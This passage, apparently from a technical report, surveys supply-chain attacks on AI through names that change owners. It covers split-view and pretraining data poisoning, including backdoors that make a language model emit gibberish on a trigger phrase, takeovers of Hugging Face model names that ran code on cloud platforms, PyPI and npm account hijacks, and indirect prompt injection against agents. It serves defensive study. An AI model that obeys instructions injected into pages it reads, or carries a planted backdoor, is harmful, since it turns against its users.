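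This makes a large, crude attack on either dataset before August 2022 unlikely. A small one could have escaped notice, since the LAION-400M sample covered only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed pictures, and the CC3M search left out domains with ten pictures or fewer. Comparing pictures by appearance can also miss an alteration designed to be hard to see. If someone altered a picture and restored it between two downloads, neither copy would contain the change.

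The researchers might also have missed some new owners, because they relied on the purchase date in a domain's public record, which would not usually show a sale like that of polyfill.io.

### Poisoned text and language models

Language models learn mostly from text, which their developers usually get from saved copies of web pages. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly collects pages from across the web. If a domain lapses after the archive saves a page, the saved text doesn't change. A new owner can only change what the crawler collects on later visits.

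Carlini and colleagues also studied an attack on text that doesn't require a change of owner. Wikipedia publishes a downloadable snapshot of its English edition twice a month, and copies the articles in a predictable order. Someone who makes a malicious edit shortly before an article is copied can get it into the snapshot, where it stays even if volunteers remove it from the live page minutes later. From past edits and corrections, the researchers estimated that up to 6.5% of English articles could be altered this way, with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They don't expect anyone to reach such rates, since Wikipedia can limit or block an editor who makes thousands of bad changes. Wikipedia could also copy articles in random order, or wait a day and include any corrections before release. Waiting a day would help little with a lapsed domain, because the buyer controls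 the page for as long as the registration lasts and volunteers can't undo the change.

A few bad pages matter only if they are enough to change a model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

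They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. In their main comparison, larger models received proportionally more text, as usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to make the model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

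If images work the same way, the number of pictures an attacker can buy is a better measure of the danger than the percentage. Even 0.01% of LAION-2B-en is more than 230,000 pictures. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the image experiment used a different kind of model and tested only one number of altered pictures per target.

The result also applies only to hidden behaviours. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how well models predicted clean text and found that general quality depends on the share of bad data. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may require more documents. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether one would survive the later training that turns a raw model into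 an assistant.

Two studies from 2026 tested this and got different results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor only in the first stage of training. The backdoor survived clean later stages, and its success rate was higher in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 4 billion parameters.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models favour one company over a competitor by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoned text raised the rate at which the model chose that company by 19 percentage points. Only 2.6 points remained after the model was trained to follow instructions on clean examples, so the effects of poisoning the first stage of training may not fully survive later stages.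 Small models kept more of the effect than large ones, the reverse of the backdoor result. This may be because ordinary training examples can easily shift a general preference but rarely affect a hidden behaviour.

The same team estimated how much text an attacker would have to publish. They considered comments on other people's websites and worked with saved pages so as not to put anything on live ones. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers put their own text in place of those comments, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text from a web page, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplying these gives the chance that text aimed at a random page ends up in the training data:

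0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The owner of a lapsed domain can write whole pages and doesn't need a comment section, so the first factor would not apply. The other two might also differ for such pages, and the study did not measure them.

Some deliberately bad text has already entered public training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use on their own websites. Some of the tools trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and one supplies text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers traced three web addresses that users had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 documents from them in Common Crawl. One page had also entered FineWeb, a widely available dataset for training language models.

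No domain changed owners in these cases, and a single page is far fewer than the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. But the study gives reason to doubt that filters would stop a more determined effort. About two thirds of the code samples from the poisoning service had made-up facts, misused functions or faulty logic, yet 93.6% of the service's samples passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. The filters judge a document mainly by its form, so fluent, well-formatted pages that a new owner puts on an old domain would probably pass them easily.

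### What governments advise

On May 22, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). CISA wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for defence contractors, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

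NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) names split-view poisoning and explains the risk from expired domains. It puts the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Both figures come from Carlini and colleagues, so the guidance is not independent evidence of the danger. Their experiment also doesn't show that $60 is enough for effective poisoning. They calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the images in some datasets, but the attacks they tested in training assumed a budget of $1,000 for each goal.

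The agencies first recommend that dataset makers publish hashes and that users discard any file that doesn't match. They also want the makers to certify, as best they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious when they published it. The certification would not prevent split-view poisoning, because the harmful change comes after publication.

Another recommendation is for dataset makers to refetch the pictures periodically and remove or flag any that have changed suspiciously. This could work for a small dataset, but in LAION-400M about 45% of the pictures had changed within nine months, presumably nearly all for innocent reasons, and no one could check 183 million pictures by hand. Starting with the domains that have new owners would help, but the agencies' list of measures for these datasets does not include checking ownership.

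Text crawled from the open web has no approved original to compare it with. For such data, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to control many of them. They advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly to avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust.

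## Model-hub names that are deleted, renamed or reused

A stranger who takes over a model's name on a hub controls the whole model, whereas one who buys lapsed domains from an image list controls at most a small part of the training data. Because some model files can run code, the stranger sometimes also gains control of the machine that loads the model. The takeover may cost nothing, since Hugging Face accounts are free. In September 2025, Unit 42 published a study of the problem, which it calls "Model Namespace Reuse". Its researchers registered the names of deleted accounts and used them to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

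### Deletion and transfer

Suppose the birdwatching team's program loads its image model from the made-up path OldLab/birds. If OldLab deletes its account, its models disappear too, and a request for OldLab/birds returns a 404 ("not found") error. At the time of Unit 42's study, the name OldLab would then have become available again. A stranger could have registered it and uploaded a different model called "birds". The old request would have worked again, and the team's program would have loaded the stranger's model.

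The team may notice, because the program fails between the deletion and the re-registration, at least on machines with no saved copy of the model. But the error message gives little information about the cause. In *Repository Not Found for url*, someone taking an online course describes an exercise that failed because it tried to fetch a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 from a path that no longer worked. The message included advice to check the spelling of the name, and to log in if the repository was private. A team that gets this message might try again a few days later and, if the download works, assume that Hugging Face has fixed a fault.

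A transfer creates a different problem. Suppose NewLab acquires OldLab and moves its model from OldLab/birds to NewLab/birds. Requests for the old path now return a 307 redirect, which programs follow to the new path. According to Unit 42, this works on the website, in the programming interface and in the common software libraries. If OldLab's administrators then delete the empty account, the redirect continues to work, but the name OldLab becomes available. If a stranger registers it and uploads a model called "birds", the platform serves that model instead of following the redirect.

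SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that this second kind of takeover may arouse less suspicion because there is no downtime. The program keeps working after both the transfer and the takeover. After the takeover, however, the download no longer passes through a redirect. A team could spot this if it recorded the final path of every download, but few people would see the end of a redirect as a warning. NewLab might not notice either, because its own page and files are untouched and the only sign might be a fall in downloads.

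People browsing Hugging Face's website can also look for the badge it shows on the pages of organisations it has verified, which a stranger's new account would presumably lack. But Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* notes that a program fetching a model by name had no way to check whether the publisher was verified.

The transfer itself is not dangerous while OldLab keeps its account, because no two accounts can have the same name. An organisation that moves its models can protect its users by leaving the old account open, even if it is empty. Users who can't rely on this can pin the model to one saved state, and the download should then fail after a takeover.

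### An earlier warning

Hugging Face had heard about much of this in 2023, when the security company Legit Security described a takeover it called "AIJacking", after "RepoJacking", a similar attack on renamed GitHub accounts. The company's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face AIJacking Attack* deals with owners who rename an account, which frees the old name without any deletion. The researchers first renamed an account of their own. Requests for the old name then went to the new one, but anyone could register the old name.

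They then looked for other people's accounts in the same position and found tens. They suspected there were many more, because their historical records of the site were incomplete. In one case, they took over "sberbank-ai", the former name of "ai-forever", an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

When Legit Security suggested that Hugging Face retire old names, the company replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular ones. That mechanism had not covered sberbank-ai, which Hugging Face blocked by hand after the report. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Hugging Face told the researchers that it retired the most popular old names automatically. The others had to be retired manually, and Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, doubted that this could keep up.

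The number of people the ai-forever takeover could have affected is unclear. The title of Legit Security's report refers to tens of thousands of developers, while Caspi spoke to The Information of hundreds of thousands of apps. Only the figure of 250,000 downloads has visible support. The number of apps that depended on these models could be much smaller, because an automated build may download the same model every day and many people try a model only once. Legit Security also sells a product that detects such names.

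But the researchers obtained a name with heavy past use, which Hugging Face's mechanism should have prevented. The mechanism still had gaps two years later, when Unit 42 could register names that cloud platforms were offering to their customers.

### Tests on two cloud platforms

Vertex AI is Google's service for building and running AI models. Customers can choose a Hugging Face model from its catalogue, Model Garden, and run it on Google's machines in a few steps. A green check mark beside a model's name means Google has verified that the model can run on the service.

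Unit 42 found several models in the catalogue that still had this check mark although their authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names on Hugging Face and published their own model at the old path. From then on, anyone who tried to deploy the original model from Google's catalogue would have received the researchers' model instead.

The replacement contained code that gave the researchers remote control of the machine that ran it. Once Vertex AI had deployed the model, they could enter its dedicated container, a walled-off part of a computer for running one program. The container had only limited access to the rest of Google Cloud. The researchers removed the backdoor from the model's repository after the demonstration.

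They repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, whose catalogue also included models by authors who no longer existed on Hugging Face. This time the researchers obtained the permissions of the "endpoint", the service through which a customer's other programs use the model. Unit 42 describes this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. An intruder's further access would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do. The researchers removed this backdoor too.

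These tests are strong evidence that the attack worked on both platforms at the time. They showed that a customer who chose a model from a large company's catalogue could get a stranger's model instead, and that the stranger's code would then run. They did not show that an intruder could reach other customers, and Unit 42 does not describe a break-in at any company. An attacker would have had to wait for someone to choose one of the affected models. A customer who had already deployed the genuine model would probably have been safe until the service downloaded it again.

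SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that Unit 42 notified Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes a response only from Google, which now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have gone. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, seven months before publishing its findings.

Unit 42 tested only whether its code would run, but a replacement model can do harm without running any code. The report gives the hypothetical example of a stranger replacing a dental model with one that gives wrong diagnoses. If the birdwatching team accepted only numerical safetensors files and allowed no accompanying code, it would block the kind of intrusion Unit 42 demonstrated. But it would still load the stranger's numbers, and the assistant might then misidentify birds in whatever way the stranger chose.

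### How old names spread

Unit 42 also searched GitHub for programs that fetch models from Hugging Face, and checked whether the accounts in the model names still existed. It found thousands of code repositories, some belonging to well-known projects, that used names a stranger could have claimed. Some of these names were for deleted models, and others were for transferred models whose old accounts no longer existed. Programs that used the old names of transferred models still worked normally, so their users had no reason to look for a problem.

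The report gives no exact count and does not separate the two kinds. Many of the repositories may use the same few models, and some may contain code that nobody runs any more. So the finding shows that reusable names were common in public code, but not how many working systems a stranger could have reached.

Some of the names were defaults, which a program uses unless the user chooses another model, so the user may never see the name of the model it fetches. Unit 42 also found reusable names in documentation, example notebooks and model cards, the pages that describe models on a hub. These do no harm until somebody copies them, but people often copy them, as Janert did with the instructions that included polyfill.io.

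Catalogues can spread a bad model to people who have never visited Hugging Face. Kaggle, Google's data science site, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found that several of them had reusable names, but it does not describe a test on Kaggle like the ones it ran on the two cloud platforms.

The danger depends on when a catalogue fetches its files. If Kaggle had copied a model before the name changed owners, its users would still receive the genuine version. If a catalogue fetches the model each time a customer requests it, as Vertex AI did in Unit 42's test, the customer gets whatever the current owner supplies. If a catalogue copies the model after a takeover, the bad version can stay in the catalogue even after Hugging Face has removed it from its own site.

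Copies of a malicious model can remain available after the original is disabled. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes five models that had 2,428 downloads before Hugging Face disabled them. A copy of one was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models. The article does not attribute these models to a change of owner, but a malicious model published under a reused name could spread in the same way.

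Hubs also host apps, small websites that let visitors try a model without installing it. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public apps on three platforms and found two weaknesses in how Hugging Face handled app names and owners. The platform made each app's web address from the account and app names in a way that could give two apps from different accounts the same address. An attacker could have used such a clash to put malicious code into other people's websites that displayed the app.

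The other weakness endangered an app's new owner rather than its users. Hugging Face issued digital passes for private apps and did not cancel them when an app changed owners, so someone who had created a pass before the change could enter the new owner's private app. The researchers reported their findings to the platforms, and Hugging Face paid them $2,369 in rewards.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

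At the end of August 2024, the company Runway deleted its widely used Hugging Face repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a free image generator. Many kinds of program that depended on the repository then failed. This was not an attack, since nobody took over the name.

Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in the LAION data used to train the model, which they had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research projects that nobody was actively maintaining. The safety experts who wrote IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) had been asking why the model was still available, and thought their questions had probably prompted its removal.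 Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model.

The same article reports more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before the removal, or about 200,000 a day. At that rate, even a one-day takeover could have delivered many copies of a stranger's model, though the number of users would be much smaller because the same machines download repeatedly.

Some of the people affected had not asked for Runway's model. Diffusers, a popular software library for image generators, has a function that loads a model from a single file. For models of this type, the function looked up the settings in Runway's repository, even if the file came from somewhere else. Nair, who was helping to fix the problem, said the function would still work for anyone who had a saved copy of the repository. Everyone else had to name another repository with suitable settings. Searching their own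 code for Runway's name would not have shown these users the dependency, because the name was in the library.

People had to correct other programs one at a time. In *Change model repo id*, hysts, a member of Hugging Face's staff, replaced Runway's path in an app's code. On September 29, a month after the removal, CaioXapelaum (2024) proposed a correction, *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, to ByteDance's sample code for one of its image models. Anyone who copied the uncorrected sample would have had the same error.

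The app's new path led to a copy of the model under a community account with no apparent connection to Runway. The account's Hugging Face page lists one team member and has shown 2.36 million downloads for the copy. There is no sign that anything is wrong with the copy, but the projects that switched to it replaced a company they knew with an account that one person may control. A developer could compare its files with a saved copy of Runway's, but someone who only wants to fix a broken program may not.

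Runway deleted only a repository, so no stranger could publish under its name as long as it kept the account. If it had also deleted the account, this would have been Unit 42's first case, in which the outage gives users some warning. If it had instead transferred the model to another organisation and then closed the account, the redirect would have hidden the change. Nobody would have complained on forums or corrected sample code, and a stranger who registered the name would have gained nearly all of its users.

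### Whether attackers have done this

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker re-registering a deleted or renamed Hugging Face account to distribute a malicious model. Researchers at Legit Security and Unit 42 carried out the documented takeovers, which show that the method worked but not how often anyone else has used it.

Attackers have succeeded on Hugging Face without reusing a deleted or renamed name. In May 2026, attackers copied an OpenAI release under a lookalike account name, and the copy reached the list of trending repositories with more than 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

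A campaign that began in September 2026 relied even less on anyone's reputation. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes 31 malicious repositories labeled as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The company Pluto Security traced them to seven accounts. The most popular repository contained only a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. It had 28,412 downloads by October 28, although Pluto Security warned that this was not the number of infected servers. The main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000.

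An attacker who will accept any victim therefore has little need to look for abandoned names. A reused name would be more useful against a particular company whose programs already fetch a model by that name, because the attacker wouldn't have to persuade anyone there to try something new. Such an attack would probably involve fewer downloads than the Qwen2 campaign and so attract less attention.

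Automated checks might not catch it either. Hugging Face's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed the harmful Python code in the most popular Qwen2 repository. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

On November 26, 2026, a researcher ran a much broader search, scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal reports that only five were malicious, the same five that had 2,428 downloads in total. This is some evidence that malicious reuse was not widespread that day. But the scan would have missed any repository that Hugging Face had already removed, and a search for malware may not detect a model that gives wrong answers.

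Researchers who find a malicious model may not be able to tell whether its name had an earlier owner. Legit Security noted in 2023 that Hugging Face, unlike GitHub, had no archive where outsiders could look up a project's past changes. An investigator who examined an account after a takeover would find a recent upload and might record the case as an ordinary malicious model.

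## Package names and the accounts behind them

Package registries usually record which account published each version and when, so investigators can often work out how an attacker gained control of a package. This is harder on a model hub. Investigators have found that a package depends on other names besides its own.

When the birdwatching team installed img2dataset, it relied on a chain of four names: the package name, the maintainer's PyPI account name, the email address that can reset the account's password, and the domain in that address. If the domain lapses, its next owner can recreate the email address. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains that the new owner may then be able to reset the password and take over the account. The package and account names stay the same.

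The maintainer may have no control over the domain of their email address. If it is a work address, the employer may close down or drop the domain years after the maintainer has left. PyPI advises maintainers whose only address is on a custom domain to add a second one from a well-known provider such as Gmail.

### Deleted package names

In 2024, anyone could register a PyPI name as soon as its owner deleted the project. *Revival Hijack*, by the software security company JFrog, describes a test of how this affected users. JFrog published an empty package from one account, deleted it, and published a different package under the same name from another account. On a computer that had the first package, pip listed the second as an ordinary update and installed it without a warning.

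JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted PyPI names that anyone could claim. About 22,000 remained after it excluded malware and spam and kept only packages with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. PyPI was losing another 309 packages a month on average, although some of these were malware. Some owners of popular packages deleted them because they no longer had time to maintain the code. Others had rewritten it under a new name or found that an official library now did the same job.

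In May 2024, JFrog registered the most downloaded of these names itself to keep attackers from taking them, and uploaded empty packages under them. Three months later, these had almost 200,000 downloads. JFrog considers this a low estimate of how many downloads an attacker could get, because it chose version numbers that would keep computers with the old versions from updating to its packages.

But a single database package accounted for about 178,000 of the downloads, or 89%. JFrog found that the Python plug-in for IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing code, was still recommending the deleted name. The other packages had far fewer downloads. A preview build of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, for example, had only 540 after JFrog claimed the name, compared with more than 800,000 before its deletion. The total is good evidence that one outdated recommendation can send many people to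 a stranger's package, but it doesn't show that forgotten pipelines often fetch deleted packages.

JFrog also found a real attack on pingdomv3, a package that worked with the website-monitoring service Pingdom. Its owner had published nothing since April 2020. On March 27, 2024, the owner released a final version, asking people to stop using the package, and deleted the project three days later. Almost immediately, someone with a new account claimed the name and published a copy of the original code, describing it as a redevelopment. On April 12, the new owner added malicious code that ran only on a certain kind of automated build server.

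JFrog's scanners detected the change that day. PyPI removed every version and barred anyone from using the name again. The malicious code was supposed to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, but the server returned nothing whenever JFrog tried it, and JFrog reports no victims. Because the new owner's first release was harmless, a user who inspected the code just after the takeover would have found nothing wrong with it.

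### Expired email domains

The best-documented takeover through an email domain involved ctx, a small Python package whose owner had released only one version, in 2014. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* reconstructs the attack from PyPI's logs. On May 14, 2022, someone registered the lapsed domain behind the owner's email address. Twelve minutes later, the attacker reset the password of the owner's account, which had no two-factor authentication. The first malicious version appeared 26 minutes after that.

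The malicious versions were available at various times over the next ten days. They collected environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords and access keys. On May 24, several people reported the takeover, and PyPI removed the project, froze the account and blocked the name.

PyPI estimated that the malicious versions of ctx had 27,000 downloads, but probably far fewer people were affected. The package normally had about 1,600 downloads a day, and most of the extra downloads came from mirrors, which automatically copy everything on PyPI. Requests from installers did not rise, and only one other project on PyPI listed ctx as a dependency.

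At about the same time, an attacker took over PHPass, a PHP library, through a lapsed GitHub account. Here, the account name itself changed owners. CNCF's *PyPI Library ctx and PHP's PHPass compromised due to account takeover* puts the impact at roughly 2.5 million downloads. Most of those downloads probably came before the attack, because according to Risky Biz News, the owner had deleted the library's releases the previous September and most developers had moved to other libraries.

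A lapsed domain can also give indirect access to a package. SC Media reports that researchers at the security company illustria found an npm package with nearly 4 million weekly downloads whose maintainer had used an email address on an expired domain. npm allows only one active email address per account, but anyone who bought the domain could have reset the maintainer's GitHub password and published malicious versions from there. A maintainer who updates their address on one service may therefore still be exposed through another.

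The newest suspected case involves node-ipc, the npm package that its own maintainer sabotaged in 2022. On May 14, 2026, someone published three malicious versions within 55 seconds, covering several release lines so that more projects would update automatically. Semgrep's *Not Your IPC, but node-ipc* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about two hours. According to Snyk's *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise* (2026), the code searched for many kinds of passwords and access keys, including those for AI tools.

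The versions came from the account of one of the package's twelve maintainers. Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, found that this account had published nothing for 1,476 days and had never released a version of node-ipc. The account's listed email address used the domain of a software company that seems to have closed. Somebody had re-registered the domain and set it up to receive mail. Carta dates this to March 10, while Snyk cites reports of May 7.

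Nobody outside npm has shown that the attacker used the domain to get in. Socket points out that this explanation assumes the account's recovery address was at that domain. Carta calls the explanation a working hypothesis and says the attacker may instead have stolen a login session or broken into the maintainer's computer. Carta's company has a commercial interest, because it sells a service that warned customers about this maintainer 15 days before the attack.

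However the attacker got in, the node-ipc maintainer's old account still had permission to publish. That permission had no expiry date, and nobody on the project had withdrawn it during four years of inactivity. By contrast, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues note that a website certificate issued to a former domain owner stops working on its expiry date.

### How many accounts are exposed

An attacker who buys a maintainer's lapsed domain still has to get past any second login step. PyPI has required one for every account active since the start of 2024. The attacker could try to persuade PyPI's staff to restore access, who may ask for proof from the maintainer's accounts on other services. If those accounts use the same email address, the attacker may be able to supply that proof.

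In 2024, npm described a less complete rule that required a second authentication step from maintainers of its most popular packages. It planned to extend this to maintainers of every package with at least a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. npm emailed other users a one-time code, which does not stop someone who controls the email address.

Researchers have counted lapsed domains but not how many of the accounts lacked a second login step. The largest count for npm is in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021), by researchers at Microsoft and North Carolina State University. They collected maintainers' addresses from the records of 1,630,101 packages, according to The Record's *Thousands of npm accounts use email addresses with expired domains*. An automatic check flagged 5,346 of the domains as possibly for sale, and the researchers confirmed that 2,818 were by looking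 up each one by hand at the registrar GoDaddy.

The number of exposed accounts could be higher, since several maintainers may share a domain. It could also be lower, because npm's public records show the address a maintainer had when publishing a package. An account can therefore appear exposed even though the maintainer has since changed the address.

JFrog's estimate was smaller, at 900 maintainers, or about 0.17% of those on npm. Together, these maintainers could publish 3,210 packages, of which 2,817 had no other maintainer who might notice a takeover. The most popular package had about 670,000 downloads a week. JFrog left out domains that had expired but were not yet for sale. Both npm counts are several years old, and no newer one appears to be public.

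PyPI's figures are more recent and come from its own account records, so they don't have the problem of outdated addresses. Between early June and August 18, 2025, PyPI stopped trusting more than 1,800 email addresses because their domains were expiring. About 1,500 of these were in the first batch, and roughly 300 followed in later weeks. The total doesn't measure how many accounts a stranger could have taken over, because some owners may have renewed their domains in time and many accounts probably had a second login step.

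Outsiders can often see the email domain that control of a package may depend on. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) found at least one valid maintainer address for 79.1% of 754,413 packages. Among packages that others use directly, the share was as high as 97.7%. The study presents this as a benefit because people who find a security flaw can report it privately. It did not check whether the domains had lapsed. Removing the addresses would hinder attackers, but it would also make it harder to warn a maintainer whose domain is about to expire.

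### One name in two registries

In December 2022, an attacker got malicious code into test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, without taking over any existing name. PyTorch published these "nightly" builds on its own package index, along with torchtriton, a package they required. Nobody had reserved the name torchtriton on PyPI, so the attacker could register it there.

Pip looked for torchtriton both on PyPI and in PyTorch's own nightly package index. PyTorch (2022) explains that PyPI took precedence, so pip installed a stranger's package instead of the genuine one. Anyone who installed the nightly build with pip on Linux between December 25 and 30, 2022, received the stranger's package. Users of the stable version were not affected.

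The malicious program could copy passwords, access keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It ran only if other code imported the "triton" part of the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so installing the package was not enough to trigger the theft. PyTorch's statement does not give the number of victims.

This was not a change of owner by the definition used for domains, because PyTorch controlled torchtriton on its own index throughout and had never controlled it on PyPI. A system that watched for new owners would not have detected it. The weak point was name resolution, because the installation instructions did not specify which registry torchtriton should come from.

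PyTorch replaced the torchtriton dependency with a package called pytorch-triton, reserved that name on PyPI, and then asked PyPI for ownership of torchtriton. npm calls this kind of attack "dependency confusion" and recommends giving private packages a prefix that belongs to the organisation. npm could block many misspelled names automatically, but it said in 2024 that it could not detect dependency confusion. A registry's operators can see only the packages it hosts, so they cannot easily tell when an outside company uses the same name.

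### Stolen access to AI packages

Attackers have compromised several packages used in AI projects since 2025. Where the cause is known, they stole access from people who still owned the package names. PyPI (2025) describes a phishing site that led to two compromised releases of num2words, a package that converts numbers to words and can prepare text for speech systems. The package's owner was still active and confirmed the removal of both releases the same day.

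LiteLLM, which lets programs use more than 100 AI models through one interface, was attacked this way twice in 2026. The first attack, in March, followed the theft of an access token through a compromised security scanner. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times.

According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the second began in May, when the project accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file containing the key but did not cancel the key. In October, an attacker used it to get a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and then the tokens of two engineers.

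A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the office. That week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker redirected the official release system to malicious code, then used one stolen token to request the release and another to approve it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in as a result.

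On June 17, 2026, an attacker used one maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean state group. Microsoft noticed the attack because someone had published the new version of the main package by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address, whereas an automated system had published earlier versions. Microsoft calls this an account takeover but does not explain how the attacker got in. Nothing in its report suggests that the maintainer had given up the account or lost an email domain.

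The cause of the latest attack is unknown. On November 17, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* estimates that people could install them for about 45 minutes. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) puts the package's normal traffic at 41,000 downloads a week. At that rate, 45 minutes would bring only about 180 downloads, including requests for older, safe versions. Five days after the attack, Microsoft had still not said how the attacker was able to publish, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*.

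These incidents suggest that stolen keys and accounts endanger popular AI packages more than changes of owner do. An active project gives an attacker more users to reach and is unlikely to abandon its name. An active owner can also respond to an attack. LiteLLM's staff discovered the October release themselves, and PyPI froze it about 1 hour and 43 minutes after publication. The owner of ctx had been absent for years, and the attacker controlled that package for ten days.

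### What the rule against overwriting protects

Packages are better protected than models or images listed by URL because PyPI does not let anyone replace a published file. JFrog reports that PyPI's security team cited this rule when responding to the problem of deleted names. If a team requests an exact version of a package whose original owner has deleted the project, the installation should fail, which at least alerts the team.

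The rule didn't fully protect users of ctx. A version can consist of several files, and in 2022 PyPI allowed an owner to add files to an old version. On May 21, a week after the takeover, the attacker deleted the original files of version 0.1.2 and four minutes later uploaded a new file labelled as another build of the same version. This didn't overwrite anything, but a team that asked for ctx 0.1.2 could then have received malicious code. Python Security recommends fixing the version number and also checking hashes, which would have blocked the new file.

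PyPI's policy makes deletions permanent, and its administrators decided not to restore the original ctx files after the attack. Anyone who had relied on the genuine package needed a saved copy.

Many people also never pin a version, so the rule does not help them. PyPI compared downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases in March with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, and estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. These users received the malicious code immediately, while PyPI received its first report only after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

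PyPI therefore recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions published in the past few days. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, node-ipc and agent-framework, which were all gone within three hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer exempts them, and it depends on someone else noticing the problem first. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM within hours, but nobody reported ctx for ten days, so a three-day wait would probably not have protected its users.

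## Tool endpoints, agent skills and pages that agents read

A team can protect itself from a bad package release by waiting three days to install it, because the previous release still works in the meantime. The same delay wouldn't work for a weather forecast, since last week's forecast is useless. The birdwatching assistant contacts the forecast server when a user asks about Saturday, and whoever controls the server's address at that moment decides the answer.

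The same is true of the web pages an agent opens during a task, and partly true of *agent skills*, which are folders of instructions and optional scripts that extend what an agent can do. Most of the evidence about these names dates from 2026, and much of it comes from security companies, which benefit when customers worry about agents.

### Why run time is different

A team can keep a copy of a model or a package, but an agent's call to a tool may leave only a few lines in a log. Hashing the tool's responses helps little, because legitimate responses, such as forecasts, also change, and a dishonest operator can send different responses to different visitors, as happened at polyfill.io.

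An ordinary weather program displays a forecast, but an agent's language model reads the forecast together with the user's request and may follow an instruction that somebody has written into it. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. If the agent has tools that can carry out the instruction, a page's new owner may be able to misdirect the agent by adding a sentence to the page, without supplying a program or finding a flaw in one.

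The birdwatching team chose its four names in advance and could have reviewed each one, but an agent with a search tool picks new addresses during every task, usually with nobody watching.

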